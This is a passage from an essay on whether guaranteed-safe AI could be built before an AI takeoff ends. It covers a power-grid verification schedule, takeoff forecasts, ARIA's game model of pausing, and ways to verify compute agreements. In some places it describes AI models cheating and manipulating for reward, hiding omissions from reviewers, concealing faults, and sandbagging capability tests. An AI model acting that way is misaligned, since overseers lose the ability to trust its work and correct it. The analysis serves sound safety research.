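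## Comparing the time needed with the speed of takeoff

If building guaranteed-safe AI for one well-understood domain takes two to three years, that would leave plenty of time in a takeoff that lasts a decade, but would be far too slow in one that lasts six months. AI speeds up some steps much more than others, so a fair comparison needs a schedule that shows which steps have to wait for others.

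### One schedule with all the steps

Take the regional grid again, with one figure chosen from within each of the earlier ranges:

- Choosing the variables takes 2 months.
- Filling gaps in the measurements takes 6 months, and encoding the science takes another 4.
- Agreeing on the specification takes 9 months, alongside the measuring and encoding.
- Proving the gatekeeper's software correct takes 21 months without AI, the figure for four people working at seL4's rate.
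- Auditing the model takes 4 months, alongside the proof.
- Running in parallel with the existing controller takes 12 months.

Steps that run side by side take as long as the slower one. If AI makes the proof *s* times faster, the total in months is:

T = 2 + max(6 + 4, 9) + max(21/*s*, 4) + 12

Without AI, *s* is 1 and the total is 45 months. With a threefold speed-up, the proof takes 7 months and the total falls to 31. At a little over fivefold, the proof takes no longer than the audit, and the total reaches 28 months. It would stay at 28 months across the planning range of 7 to 15 times, and even if the prover finished instantly.

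The 21 months cover only the gatekeeper's code. Nobody has timed the proofs about the grid, such as the search for a barrier certificate. If all the proofs together needed 60 months without AI, a faster prover would keep shortening the total time until the speed-up reached 15 times, but the total could not fall below 28 months.

To finish sooner, people have to shorten the other steps. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

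| Change | Total | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 45 months | The proof |
| AI makes the proof ten times faster | 28 months | The year of parallel running |
| AI also drafts the model and helps with the audit | 24 months | The year of parallel running, then the specification |
| Cautious bounds replace new measurements, and the parties agree on a specification in three months | 18 months | The year of parallel running |
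| The controller starts work with limited powers after two months of parallel running | 8 months | The specification |
| The model and the agreed specification exist before the work starts | 4 months | The proof and the trial, at two months each |

In the third row, AI halves the time for choosing variables and for the audit, and cuts the encoding to one month. This saves only four months, because the negotiations now take longer than the measuring and encoding.

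In the next two rows, people save time by accepting more cost or risk. The cautious bounds require more reserve capacity, and a three-month negotiation leaves little time to consult customers. A controller that has run for two months may never have operated in winter. Better AI could search more thoroughly for situations in which the controller fails, but the operator would still have to decide whether that was a good enough substitute for a year of operation in real weather.

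### How long a takeoff might last

Few researchers have tried to estimate how long a takeoff would last. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, a takeoff can be measured from the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that could replace all of an AI company's programmers, to the arrival of superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all mental tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

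Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that this takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The remaining 40% includes cases where progress stalls until developers get more computing power. The model's estimates were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

The result depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in taste helps produce the next, but good ideas become harder to find. The balance between these effects determines whether each doubling of AI's boost to research takes more or less time than the one before. In the model's central case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and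 in 17% each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the last.

If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take less than ten months. If each takes 1.2 times as long instead, they take six and a half years, although growth in computing power would shorten that. Whether takeoff is fast or slow therefore depends on small differences in this ratio, which nobody can measure yet.

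The forecasters also found that early takeoffs tend to be fast. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share with such rapid doublings rose from 17% to 35%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, isn't sure this is right, because a later takeoff could draw on far more computing power. He also trusts the model less about takeoff itself than about when takeoff will start.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought study the same feedback through past declines in the computing AI needs to reach a given level of performance. The AI Futures Project prefers to model research taste, which it expects to drive most of any software-only intelligence explosion.

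Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in computing power or human staff. Their condition is a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI capability) × (extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They put the first term at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle term must be more than about 0.15. That means one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

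For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times faster with AI. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was close to zero, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and it is probably too high because people tend to overestimate such gains. But it is an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is rising.

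Meeting the condition would not determine how long the acceleration lasts. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each cost £50m. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls from £100m to £55m, but it can't fall below £50m unless AI makes the other cheaper too. An acceleration could therefore end after a short spurt, for the same reason that the grid schedule stops at 28 months. Shortages of experimental computing, data or human judgement could have a similar effect. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's researchers write that the evidence for these bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

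### The forecasts of November 2026

Many forecasters now expect takeoff to start sooner than they did then. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI progress is now roughly twice as fast as in previous years. They would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and they guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. They published the update quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

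Others agree on the direction. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster gains within a year or two (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano, 2026). *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions that also includes many sceptics, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

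There are good reasons for doubt. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the METR report as proprietary, so outsiders can't check it. The researchers also measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first on that kind of task, so a doubling in the pace of progress on these tests does not show that AI is improving twice as fast at modelling a grid.

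These forecasts are mainly about when takeoff starts, and a takeoff that starts in 2027 could still last for years. But a programme can't safely wait until AI progress has obviously accelerated. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it speed up. Progress can also be rapid without self-amplification, so speed alone is a poor sign that self-amplification has begun.

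### Which schedules finish in time

Suppose that work on the grid starts on the first day of takeoff and the development window stays open until the last day. This assumption is generous, because AI could become able to cause a catastrophe well before superintelligence.

Only the four-month schedule, in which the model and specification are ready in advance, fits within a six-month takeoff. The eight-month schedule is two months too long, even though the operator has accepted a good deal of extra risk.

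In a three-year takeoff, the 28-month schedule finishes eight months early. But if the window closes halfway through, the operator has 18 months and needs cautious bounds and a quick agreement, with no time for a failed proof or a dispute. In a ten-year takeoff, even the 45-month schedule without AI fits, and the operator could use what it learned from the first version to build a second.

Lifland forecasts a 40% chance that takeoff lasts longer than three years and a 70% chance that it lasts longer than one. A programme that needs 28 months from the start of takeoff would therefore have between a 40% and a 70% chance of finishing in time, or less if the window closes early. He made the forecast almost a year before the METR report, which might change his estimate.

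Starting a year before takeoff helps most if takeoff is fast. It triples the time available in a six-month takeoff, from 6 months to 18, but increases it by only a tenth in a ten-year takeoff. If takeoff began in July 2027 and lasted a year, a team that started in January 2027 would have 18 months. Under this schedule, it could finish only by accepting the cautious bounds and the hurried agreement.

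### The timing dilemma in the 2023 plan

The Open Agency Architecture faces a harder version of this problem, because Kolly and Segerie expected its AI modellers to become available only after AI could begin to improve itself. They hoped for help from AI that was almost general but not yet too dangerous, so the plan has to fit into the period when such AI exists.

Faster AI progress shortens the time between a competent AI modeller and a dangerous system. Suppose that time is two years at the old pace. If AI research runs twice as fast, people have one year to use the modellers. If it runs ten times as fast, they have about ten weeks. The 24-month grid schedule, the first in the table that relies on AI modellers, would fit only at the old pace, and would take the full two years. A world model covering nearly everything would not fit even at the old pace.

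Events have partly followed the order that Kolly and Segerie feared. AI seems to have started speeding up its own development at Anthropic, while no team has published a world model of a physical domain that AI wrote and experts then fully audited. But the threshold Kolly and Segerie described may be less abrupt than they thought. If Cunningham and colleagues are right that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, AI can speed up research for some time without an intelligence explosion.

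People might also get more modelling work from weaker AI. A sceptical reader of the 2023 plan discussed it with Dalrymple and reported that Dalrymple was much more optimistic about making systems like GPT-4 very useful with the right methods. If Dalrymple is right, modelling can start earlier and the dilemma is less severe. Modelling a narrow domain also takes less skill, because engineers can correct a draft.

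Even with perfect modellers, the plan calls for people to check the world model line by line. Kolly and Segerie report Vanessa Kosoy's claim that only three people in the world fully understood the theory behind the model's treatment of uncertainty. At the rate assumed earlier, checking ten million lines takes about 250 person-years, so three people would need more than 80 years. Better software could hide most of the theory, so reviewers would need to know only their own field. But someone would have to build that software and train hundreds of reviewers before the modellers arrived, or developers would have to agree to wait for both.

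### Helpers that people can check and helpers that people must trust

Because a small program checks every proof, people can use a prover that is much more capable than they are, and a faster takeoff gives them more proofs each month.

A modeller's output has no equivalent test. People have to find its omissions, so once the reviewers are fully occupied, a faster modeller does not produce trustworthy models any faster. The team of four engineers described earlier needed about five weeks to check a 20,000-line model. If an AI wrote a new model of that size every day, after two weeks the team would have well over a year of checking left to do.

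Reviewers can reduce their work with some tests. They can hold back the records of the last two winters and see whether the model allows for what happened, although this can't check for events missing from the records. They can also ask other AI systems to look for mistakes. If three systems each find 70% of the errors, and each misses errors independently of the others, together they find about 97%. But systems trained on similar data tend to miss the same errors, and a dishonest modeller would choose an omission that it expected them to miss.

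This possibility becomes more serious as AI improves. Christiano argues that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If this continues, AI modellers will become able to describe a large part of the world when people have the least reason to trust them.

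Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to easily checked tasks, such as software and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities. That would make provers far better while modellers improved slowly. It would also help attackers, because breaking into a computer is an easily checked task too. Verified software would then be easier to produce and more urgently needed, but a guarantee about a grid would still require a model of the grid first.

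### The case that a fast takeoff helps

If AI advances as fast as the November forecasts suggest, it will do most of the work on guarantees. Programmers will be able to ask an AI for formal verification, much as they now ask for code, without learning to do it themselves. The incentive to verify software should also grow, because capable AI will search unverified software for weaknesses and probably find them. On this view, supporters of guaranteed-safe AI should spend the time before takeoff deciding what they want proved, and let AI write the proofs.

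The security side of this argument has some precedent. In ARIA's account of its pivot, Dalrymple points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which showed about a decade ago that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. He thinks AI may make formal verification faster and cheaper. In the grid schedule, AI reduces the proof work from 21 months to about two, which supports his view.

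The reply is that people's habits and existing equipment would then determine the pace. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that technical solutions are not enough unless people put them into practice worldwide. Companies can be slow to change even when a tool is available. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

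Physical equipment takes even longer to install. If a grid operator has to fit new control hardware in 600 substations, and each of its ten crews can finish one a week, the work takes 60 weeks. AI could plan the routes and test the hardware in advance, but only more crews or capable robots would speed up the installation itself. Software can also require work on site. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The company withdrew the file in less than two hours, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and some businesses took days to recover.

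AI chips are a partial exception, because the stock grows so fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If every new chip ran only certified programs, the old chips would make up 30% of capacity after one year and 9% after two. But the old chips would still exist, and better algorithms would make them more useful. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers need only a third as much computing each year to reach a given ability. At that rate, the old chips could do nine times as much after two years. The calculation also starts on the day compliant chips go on sale, and nobody can say when that will be.

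A big enough scare might quickly change operators' habits. Physical projects can move fast when someone wants them enough, as when AI companies built enormous data centres in a short time because they expected large returns. But if operators want proofs only after AI causes a disaster, a fast takeoff may leave only weeks before a much worse one.

Social resistance can also slow AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This might lengthen a takeoff, but resistance slows gatekeepers more, because a gatekeeper needs the consent of an operator, a regulator and the customers, while an AI company improving its own models needs mainly chips, power and its own staff.

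### Which takeoff each target needs

A verified software component suits a fast takeoff best because its world model is small and it can be built quickly, though users still have to install it. In 2026, teams of one or two researchers using AI agents finished substantial verified systems in one to four months. Dalrymple gave shorter timelines as a reason for ARIA to move towards such work.

A gatekeeper for one domain depends on a takeoff of at least two or three years, or on a head start that includes the model and the agreement. Dalrymple assumed more time in the first thesis than the November forecasts allow. But once running, the gatekeeper stays useful as AI improves, until an AI can exploit things that the world model leaves out.

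The Open Agency Architecture depends on a slow takeoff, or on an agreement to slow it down. Its founders planned to set up the international consortium by 2029, but Lifland and colleagues now expect AIs to take over AI research in 2027. If Lifland and colleagues are right, takeoff will begin before the consortium that was supposed to build the world model exists.

AI could write and verify the code for Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts during a fast takeoff, and automated proving helps most with this part of the proposal. Manufacturers would still need years to design compliant hardware and replace dangerous equipment all over the world.

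Scientist AI is an attempt to solve the trust problem directly. If it worked, a fast takeoff would be much less threatening, because people could rely on the predictor instead of describing every domain by hand. But LawZero has no date for the guarantee, so there is no schedule to compare with the speed of takeoff.

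## Obtaining more time by agreement

If takeoff would end before a guarantee is ready, the people building the guarantee can try to make takeoff last longer. One company or state can't slow it much alone, because its rivals would carry on, so the extra time depends on several of them keeping an agreement.

### Which programmes depend on a slowdown

A verified software component doesn't need an agreement. One or two researchers can finish it in a few months, and its users benefit whatever the AI companies do. A gatekeeper for one domain is also useful without an agreement, but it may come too late. In a six-month takeoff, a one-year halt would leave just enough time for the grid schedule with cautious bounds and a hurried negotiation, with no room for a setback.

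Kolly and Segerie write that the Open Agency Architecture would require the major laboratories to agree on "halting the development of increasingly larger models for at least a year". Training a policy inside a simulated world is slow and expensive, so a laboratory that did it while others trained ordinary models would fall behind. The year seems to cover mainly that training, because Kolly and Segerie allow for a longer halt if the simulation needs a lot of computing power. In the grid schedule, the model, the specification and the audit take 16 months even for one region, so a halt that also covered building a model of nearly everything would last far longer than a year.

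Dalrymple still wanted the consortium "to not feel like a slowdown to capabilities accelerationists". In the same document, he explained that he thought decision-makers would join a coalition more readily if they could see how it would govern the resulting AI, and if that looked better for everyone than the status quo. The plan would give them a goal as well as a danger to avoid. Limits on computing power could then be justified by fairness and public benefit as well as by technical warnings. He also thought the laboratories' different strengths suited different parts of the plan, so they could share the work as countries do on the International Space Station.

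This is a sensible way to recruit members, but Dalrymple says the argument works only if decision-makers believe that even the winner of a race runs a real risk of catastrophe. The 2029 date is also less reassuring now that Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts need nearly every chip maker to cooperate, so they depend on an agreement too. Scientist AI doesn't formally need an agreement, because a single developer could use the predictor as a guardrail. But its guarantee has no date, so nobody can say how long a slowdown it would need if rival developers were moving fast.

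### ARIA's model of when rivals would wait

The first version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (ARIA, 2024) ends with a small mathematical game about whether rivals would agree to wait. Two players, such as two states, each choose once between safe design and mainstream AI. Safe design means using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the period of acute danger has ended. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI without an accident is worth 1.

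Dalrymple assumes that:

- Mainstream AI leads to an accident with a probability of 50%, and safe design with a probability of 0.6%.
- Two players who make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning. A player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins only 5% of the time.
- If a mainstream player wins, the loser keeps 10% of the value. If a safe-design player wins, the loser keeps at least 99%, because the winner shares.

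Waiting has a cost, which the model expresses as α, the share of mainstream AI's value that safe design still delivers:

α = α₀(1 − γ^*T*) + γ^*T*

Here *T* is the number of years of research needed, and α₀ is the economic value of safe design during those years, as a fraction of what unconstrained AI would earn. The discount factor γ is 1/1.0533, based on the US interest rate at the time, so each year of delay reduces the value of later income by about 5%. Suppose the research takes 13 years and safe design earns 6% of the full value in the meantime. Income after year 13 makes up 51% of the total discounted value. The first 13 years make up the other 49%, and safe design earns 6% of that, or about 3%. Adding the 51% and the 3% gives an α of 0.54.

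With these numbers, if both players race, each gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.28. If both choose safe design, each gets about 0.99α. A player who races against a safe-design rival gets 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, plus about 0.05α for cases where the rival wins and shares. A player who chooses safe design against a racer gets about 0.05 + 0.05α.

The table applies these formulas to the thesis's three points and adds one invented case of 20 years and 6% to show the game in between.

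| Research time and value along the way | α | Both choose safe design | Race while the other is safe | Both race | Safe while the other races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years, 3% ("current perception") | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Deadlock |
| 20 years, 6% (invented) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.07 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 13 years, 6% ("perception after a successful programme") | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 | Stag hunt |
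| 10 years, 20% ("reality after a successful programme") | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.08 | Stag hunt |

When α is below about 0.28, the game is a deadlock. Both players would rather race than wait together, so there is nothing to negotiate. In a prisoner's dilemma, both would be better off waiting together, but each gains by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement needs a penalty for breaking it. Above an α of about 0.51, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player does best by doing what the other does. In a simple version from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who don't get 1 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Neither gains by cheating a partner who is certain to cooperate, but cooperating alone is the worst outcome.

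Near these values, shortening the research by one year raises α about as much as gaining another five percentage points of value along the way. This is why the thesis puts so much weight on the research time. It also means that the agreement depends on how long the players believe the research will take, and ARIA hoped its results would change that belief.

Dalrymple wrote that a research period of less than 15 years, with more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way, would allow a cooperative equilibrium. This goal is slightly too loose for the thesis's own model, because at exactly 15 years and 5%, α is 0.49, which still gives a prisoner's dilemma. With 5% along the way, the research has to take no more than about 14 years to allow a cooperative equilibrium.

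### Testing the assumptions

A stag hunt allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. At 13 years and 6%, a player gains only 0.03 by waiting with a cooperative rival, but loses 0.20 by waiting while the rival races. Waiting is therefore better only if the player is at least 87% sure that the rival will wait too. At 10 years and 20%, the required confidence falls to 55%. The model has only two players, and a real agreement might need ten companies to comply. If each of the other nine had an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all nine did would be 63%. That would be enough in the 10-year case but not in the 13-year case.

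Dalrymple chose the 50% accident risk because it is the least confident estimate in a technical sense, never far from the truth in either direction. It is a reasonable placeholder, but not evidence of the actual risk. The 13-year case remains a stag hunt only if the players estimate the risk of an accident at 47% or more, and the 10-year case only if they estimate it at 33% or more. A leader who thinks the risk is 20% faces a prisoner's dilemma in both cases.

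This may explain some of the disagreement about which game the AI race is. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates building nuclear weapons from using them. If building costs 1 and the first side to finish can take 2 from the other, each side builds regardless of what the other does. Using the weapons is a stag hunt when the other side can retaliate, because neither side gains by striking first. In ARIA's model, mainstream AI resembles building the weapons if people think accidents are unlikely, and using them if people think accidents are likely.

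Patience matters just as much. Dalrymple based the discount rate on interest rates to reflect how large investors value time. If the players discount the future by 10% a year, the 13-year case becomes a prisoner's dilemma and the 10-year case is barely a stag hunt. If they discount it by 1%, even 75 years of research with 6% of the value along the way is still a stag hunt. In an appendix chart that uses the 1% rate, ARIA varies the accident risk for the 10-year case. At low risk the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt above about 9% and stops being a conflict at about 90%, when safe design is the better choice even against a racer.

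These results depend on the assumption about sharing. If the winner of a safe-design race kept most of the value, as a mainstream winner does, and left the loser 10%, even the 10-year case would be a prisoner's dilemma. It stays a stag hunt only if the loser receives at least 46% as much as the winner, and the 13-year case requires at least 86%. The slowdown therefore depends on the bargaining procedure in the Open Agency Architecture, which is also a way to write the specification. Before either player knows who will be ahead, both have to believe that the winner will share the value.

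The model also assumes that the research succeeds on schedule. If the guarantees never arrive, safe design keeps yielding α₀, or 20% of the value, which is less than the 28% that both players get by racing. The players might start racing as soon as they lost confidence in the schedule, so a long agreement would need visible progress, and perhaps useful products every few years, to last.

### Plans that pause before building the guarantees

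In ARIA's model, the promise of guarantees makes an agreement possible. Other plans put the agreement first and the guarantees later. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, set up international institutions to keep the ban stable, and then develop the science of AI that stays under human control.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. Its drafters accept that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI, could leak sensitive information through inspections, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they think racing to build superintelligence would be worse.

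A strict pause that starts early may stop developers from building the near-AGI modellers that the 2023 plan for guaranteed-safe AI relies on. People would then have decades to write world models with weaker assistants. That would suit audits, measurements and negotiations, but drafting the models would take longer.

Plan A would let AI advance further before stopping. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out the plan, describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasters present it as a recommendation and not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to it, summarises the steps:

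- In the late 2020s, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit.
- From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared limit on ability, which both countries raise at the same rate.
- In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.
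- Once people are confident in the results, perhaps around 2040, they hand some safeguards to aligned AI, including control over nuclear weapons, and allow superintelligence.

Proof plays a small part in this plan. While the expert-level AI is working, safety depends mainly on keeping it in secure data centres and having people and other AI systems watch it. In the best case, researchers would replace today's models with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction, but the plan can go ahead without such a proof.

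Still, Plan A would let AI become strong enough to do the modelling that the Open Agency Architecture needs, and then hold it at that level for several years. At the rate assumed earlier, 25 reviewers could check a world model of ten million lines in a decade. But people would have to check the work of AI that they don't yet fully trust, and a dishonest modeller could leave out the facts that matter.

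The forecasters also explain why the pause can't last forever. The nuclear treaties START and New START lasted for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *Introducing Plan A* also lists risks that continue during a delay, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

Hidden chips also limit how much time a deal could provide. Plan A estimates that each side could locate 98.5% of the other's chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The decade estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, then after just under four years the hidden 1.5% could do what the country's whole stock could do on the day of the deal. A deal might slow that improvement,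 since companies would run fewer risky experiments. But Plan A also asks companies to publish their research, which a secret project could use.

If the deal collapsed, the two countries would resume the race with many more chips than they had at the start. At the growth rate cited earlier, the world's computing capacity would increase a hundredfold in less than four years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), interviewing Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, report that the plan would therefore have the countries destroy the data centres built during the deal. Without that step, a programme that used the pause only to prepare could face a much faster takeoff afterwards.

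### Making an agreement checkable

In the stag hunt, a player needs to be confident that the other side is also waiting, and inspections can provide that confidence. AI chips are a good first thing to inspect. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing and that large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A state doesn't need the other side's permission to look for undeclared data centres in satellite and thermal images, or to check electricity use, customs records and reports from whistleblowers.

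These methods reveal where the chips are, but inspectors need access or special hardware to learn what the chips are doing. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are changes to the chips, or devices attached to them, that let someone else check or limit their use. Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Under one scheme, operators would install single-purpose verification devices in their data centres, and the two sides would also set up a data centre that both had checked and trusted.

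Suppose an agreement forbids training above a certain size. A device at the edge of each server could record a short digital fingerprint of the data entering and leaving. The operator would declare what each job was, and a trusted data centre would pick jobs at random, rerun them and compare the fingerprints. If the centre reran 1% of all jobs and an illegal training run took up 500 jobs, the chance of picking none of those 500 would be less than 1%. The operator wouldn't have to show its models to a rival, provided the centre kept them secret.

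The comparison is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, or when the steps run in a different order. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system that could be added to existing data centres. A commenter on the draft argues that forcing every calculation to be repeatable would mean re-engineering all the software and would slow most work, honest or not. Companies would then have a strong reason to keep serious work on machines outside the system, which covers only the chips that its members enrol. Allowing small differences would reduce these problems, but it might make cheating easier to hide.

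The financial cost seems modest by comparison. In the interview, Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that the continuing cost would be 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* says the monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare. These estimates come from supporters and don't include the work that companies would lose if the commenter is right.

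Formal proof could make such devices more trustworthy. Proving a claim such as "this device never undercounts the chip's calculations" requires a model of the device and its attackers, which is far smaller than a model of society. AI agents can now verify software of that size quickly. Proving that nobody can tamper with the physical device is still an open problem, so inspectors would probably also need to seal and visit the devices.

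Dalrymple wanted the modelling tools from ARIA's programme to be open source because he hoped they would become a shared platform on which different parties could check proofs that each other's AI complied with international rules. Ammann's thesis suggests techniques such as zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to prove that a training run stayed within a limit without showing its data.

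If algorithms keep improving at the rate cited earlier, a limit on computing also has to fall by two-thirds each year to hold AI at a fixed level of ability. Plan A's limit on ability avoids this problem, but inspectors would have to measure ability with tests, and a capable model might hide what it can do.

### Where pacing stands in late 2026

The technical work has attracted more attention this year. In August 2026, Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* called AI verification an orphaned problem, because many influential people had noticed it but nobody had taken charge of it. Researchers at a two-day workshop in Berkeley then mostly agreed on what a minimum working product should be. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposed that the US government's AI standards centre help lead a verification consortium to coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable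 data centre. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for many teams to build competing designs and for a red team to publish its results, including failures. It compares this with Project Vela, the American programme that developed ways to detect nuclear tests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators would make it easier to check a later agreement, but they wouldn't add time by themselves.

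Later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on very advanced AI. Reuters reported that Beijing also agreed to talks, and the next exchange is due by November. Nobody has announced a limit on training or the length of a pause. The day after the announcement, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. ARIA had already become less confident that an international consensus would come in time.

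The proposals also differ widely in how much time they would provide. A year would help a gatekeeper that was already well under way. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a Plan A author as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", while *A Narrow Path* would allow twenty years. Ten years is enough for four consecutive 28-month grid projects, or for many in parallel. It also matches the research time in ARIA's most hopeful case, though that figure was an assumption about how fast guarantees could protect the world from rogue AI. Nobody has shown that a world model broad enough for the Open Agency Architecture would be ready in ten years, and one reader of the 2023 plan guessed sixty.

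Plan A's ten-year slowdown would also be easier to agree to than ARIA's, because the economy would still grow very fast. Kokotajlo's team describes growth of about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. If slowed AI still delivered half of unconstrained AI's value for ten years, α in ARIA's model would be 0.80. A player would then need to be only 41% sure that the other would wait, compared with 55% in ARIA's 10-year case. Most guaranteed-safe AI programmes would struggle to deliver that much value, since a gatekeeper blocks whatever it can't prove safe.

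Kokotajlo doesn't expect a few months to be enough for alignment. A dishonest AI could hide its faults until it was too late, and developers might have to stop and retrain several times on the way to superintelligence. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for humans alone, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers might finish in a few years. Those researchers would do less to speed up guarantees for physical systems, as the grid schedule shows.

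Some measures could add time before any treaty exists. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and 20% for research. If a company now spent 60% on research, the rule would cut its research computing to a third of the current level. Progress would slow by less than that, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, which relies heavily on it.

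Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. By that estimate, a programme that can succeed only with a ten-year agreement has at most a one-in-five chance of getting the time it needs. Even if something like Plan A happened, Kokotajlo says there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

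## Choosing what to build first when the time available is unknown

Planners can't count on a ten-year agreement, and takeoff might last a few months or more than a decade. It therefore makes sense to consider what the work would be worth if it had to stop early. Some projects protect people as each part is finished, while others do so only once every part is in place.

### Why partial protection can be worth little

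A browser maker can replace one encryption routine with a version proven correct. This makes every user slightly safer, even if nobody ever verifies the rest of the browser. A verified kernel or firewall also helps its first user before anyone else adopts it.

A broad world model with an enforced gatekeeper takes much longer to become useful. Suppose modellers have described power grids and chemistry but not finance, and an AI proposes a plan that involves buying a chemical company. The gatekeeper must either block the plan or let part of it through unchecked, which removes the guarantee. If it blocks every plan that the model doesn't fully cover, the system is nearly useless. The gatekeeper also has to be hard to avoid, because an AI running on unregistered chips can act without passing through it.

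An attacker chooses where to attack, so one unverified route can be enough to bypass all the proofs in a system. Suppose ten routes lead to the switches in a substation, such as the control software, an engineer's laptop and the manufacturer's maintenance login. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance on each route, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Closing five routes with proofs lowers it to 67%, and closing nine lowers it to 20%. The first five proofs therefore reduce the risk by 22 percentage points, and the last five by 67.

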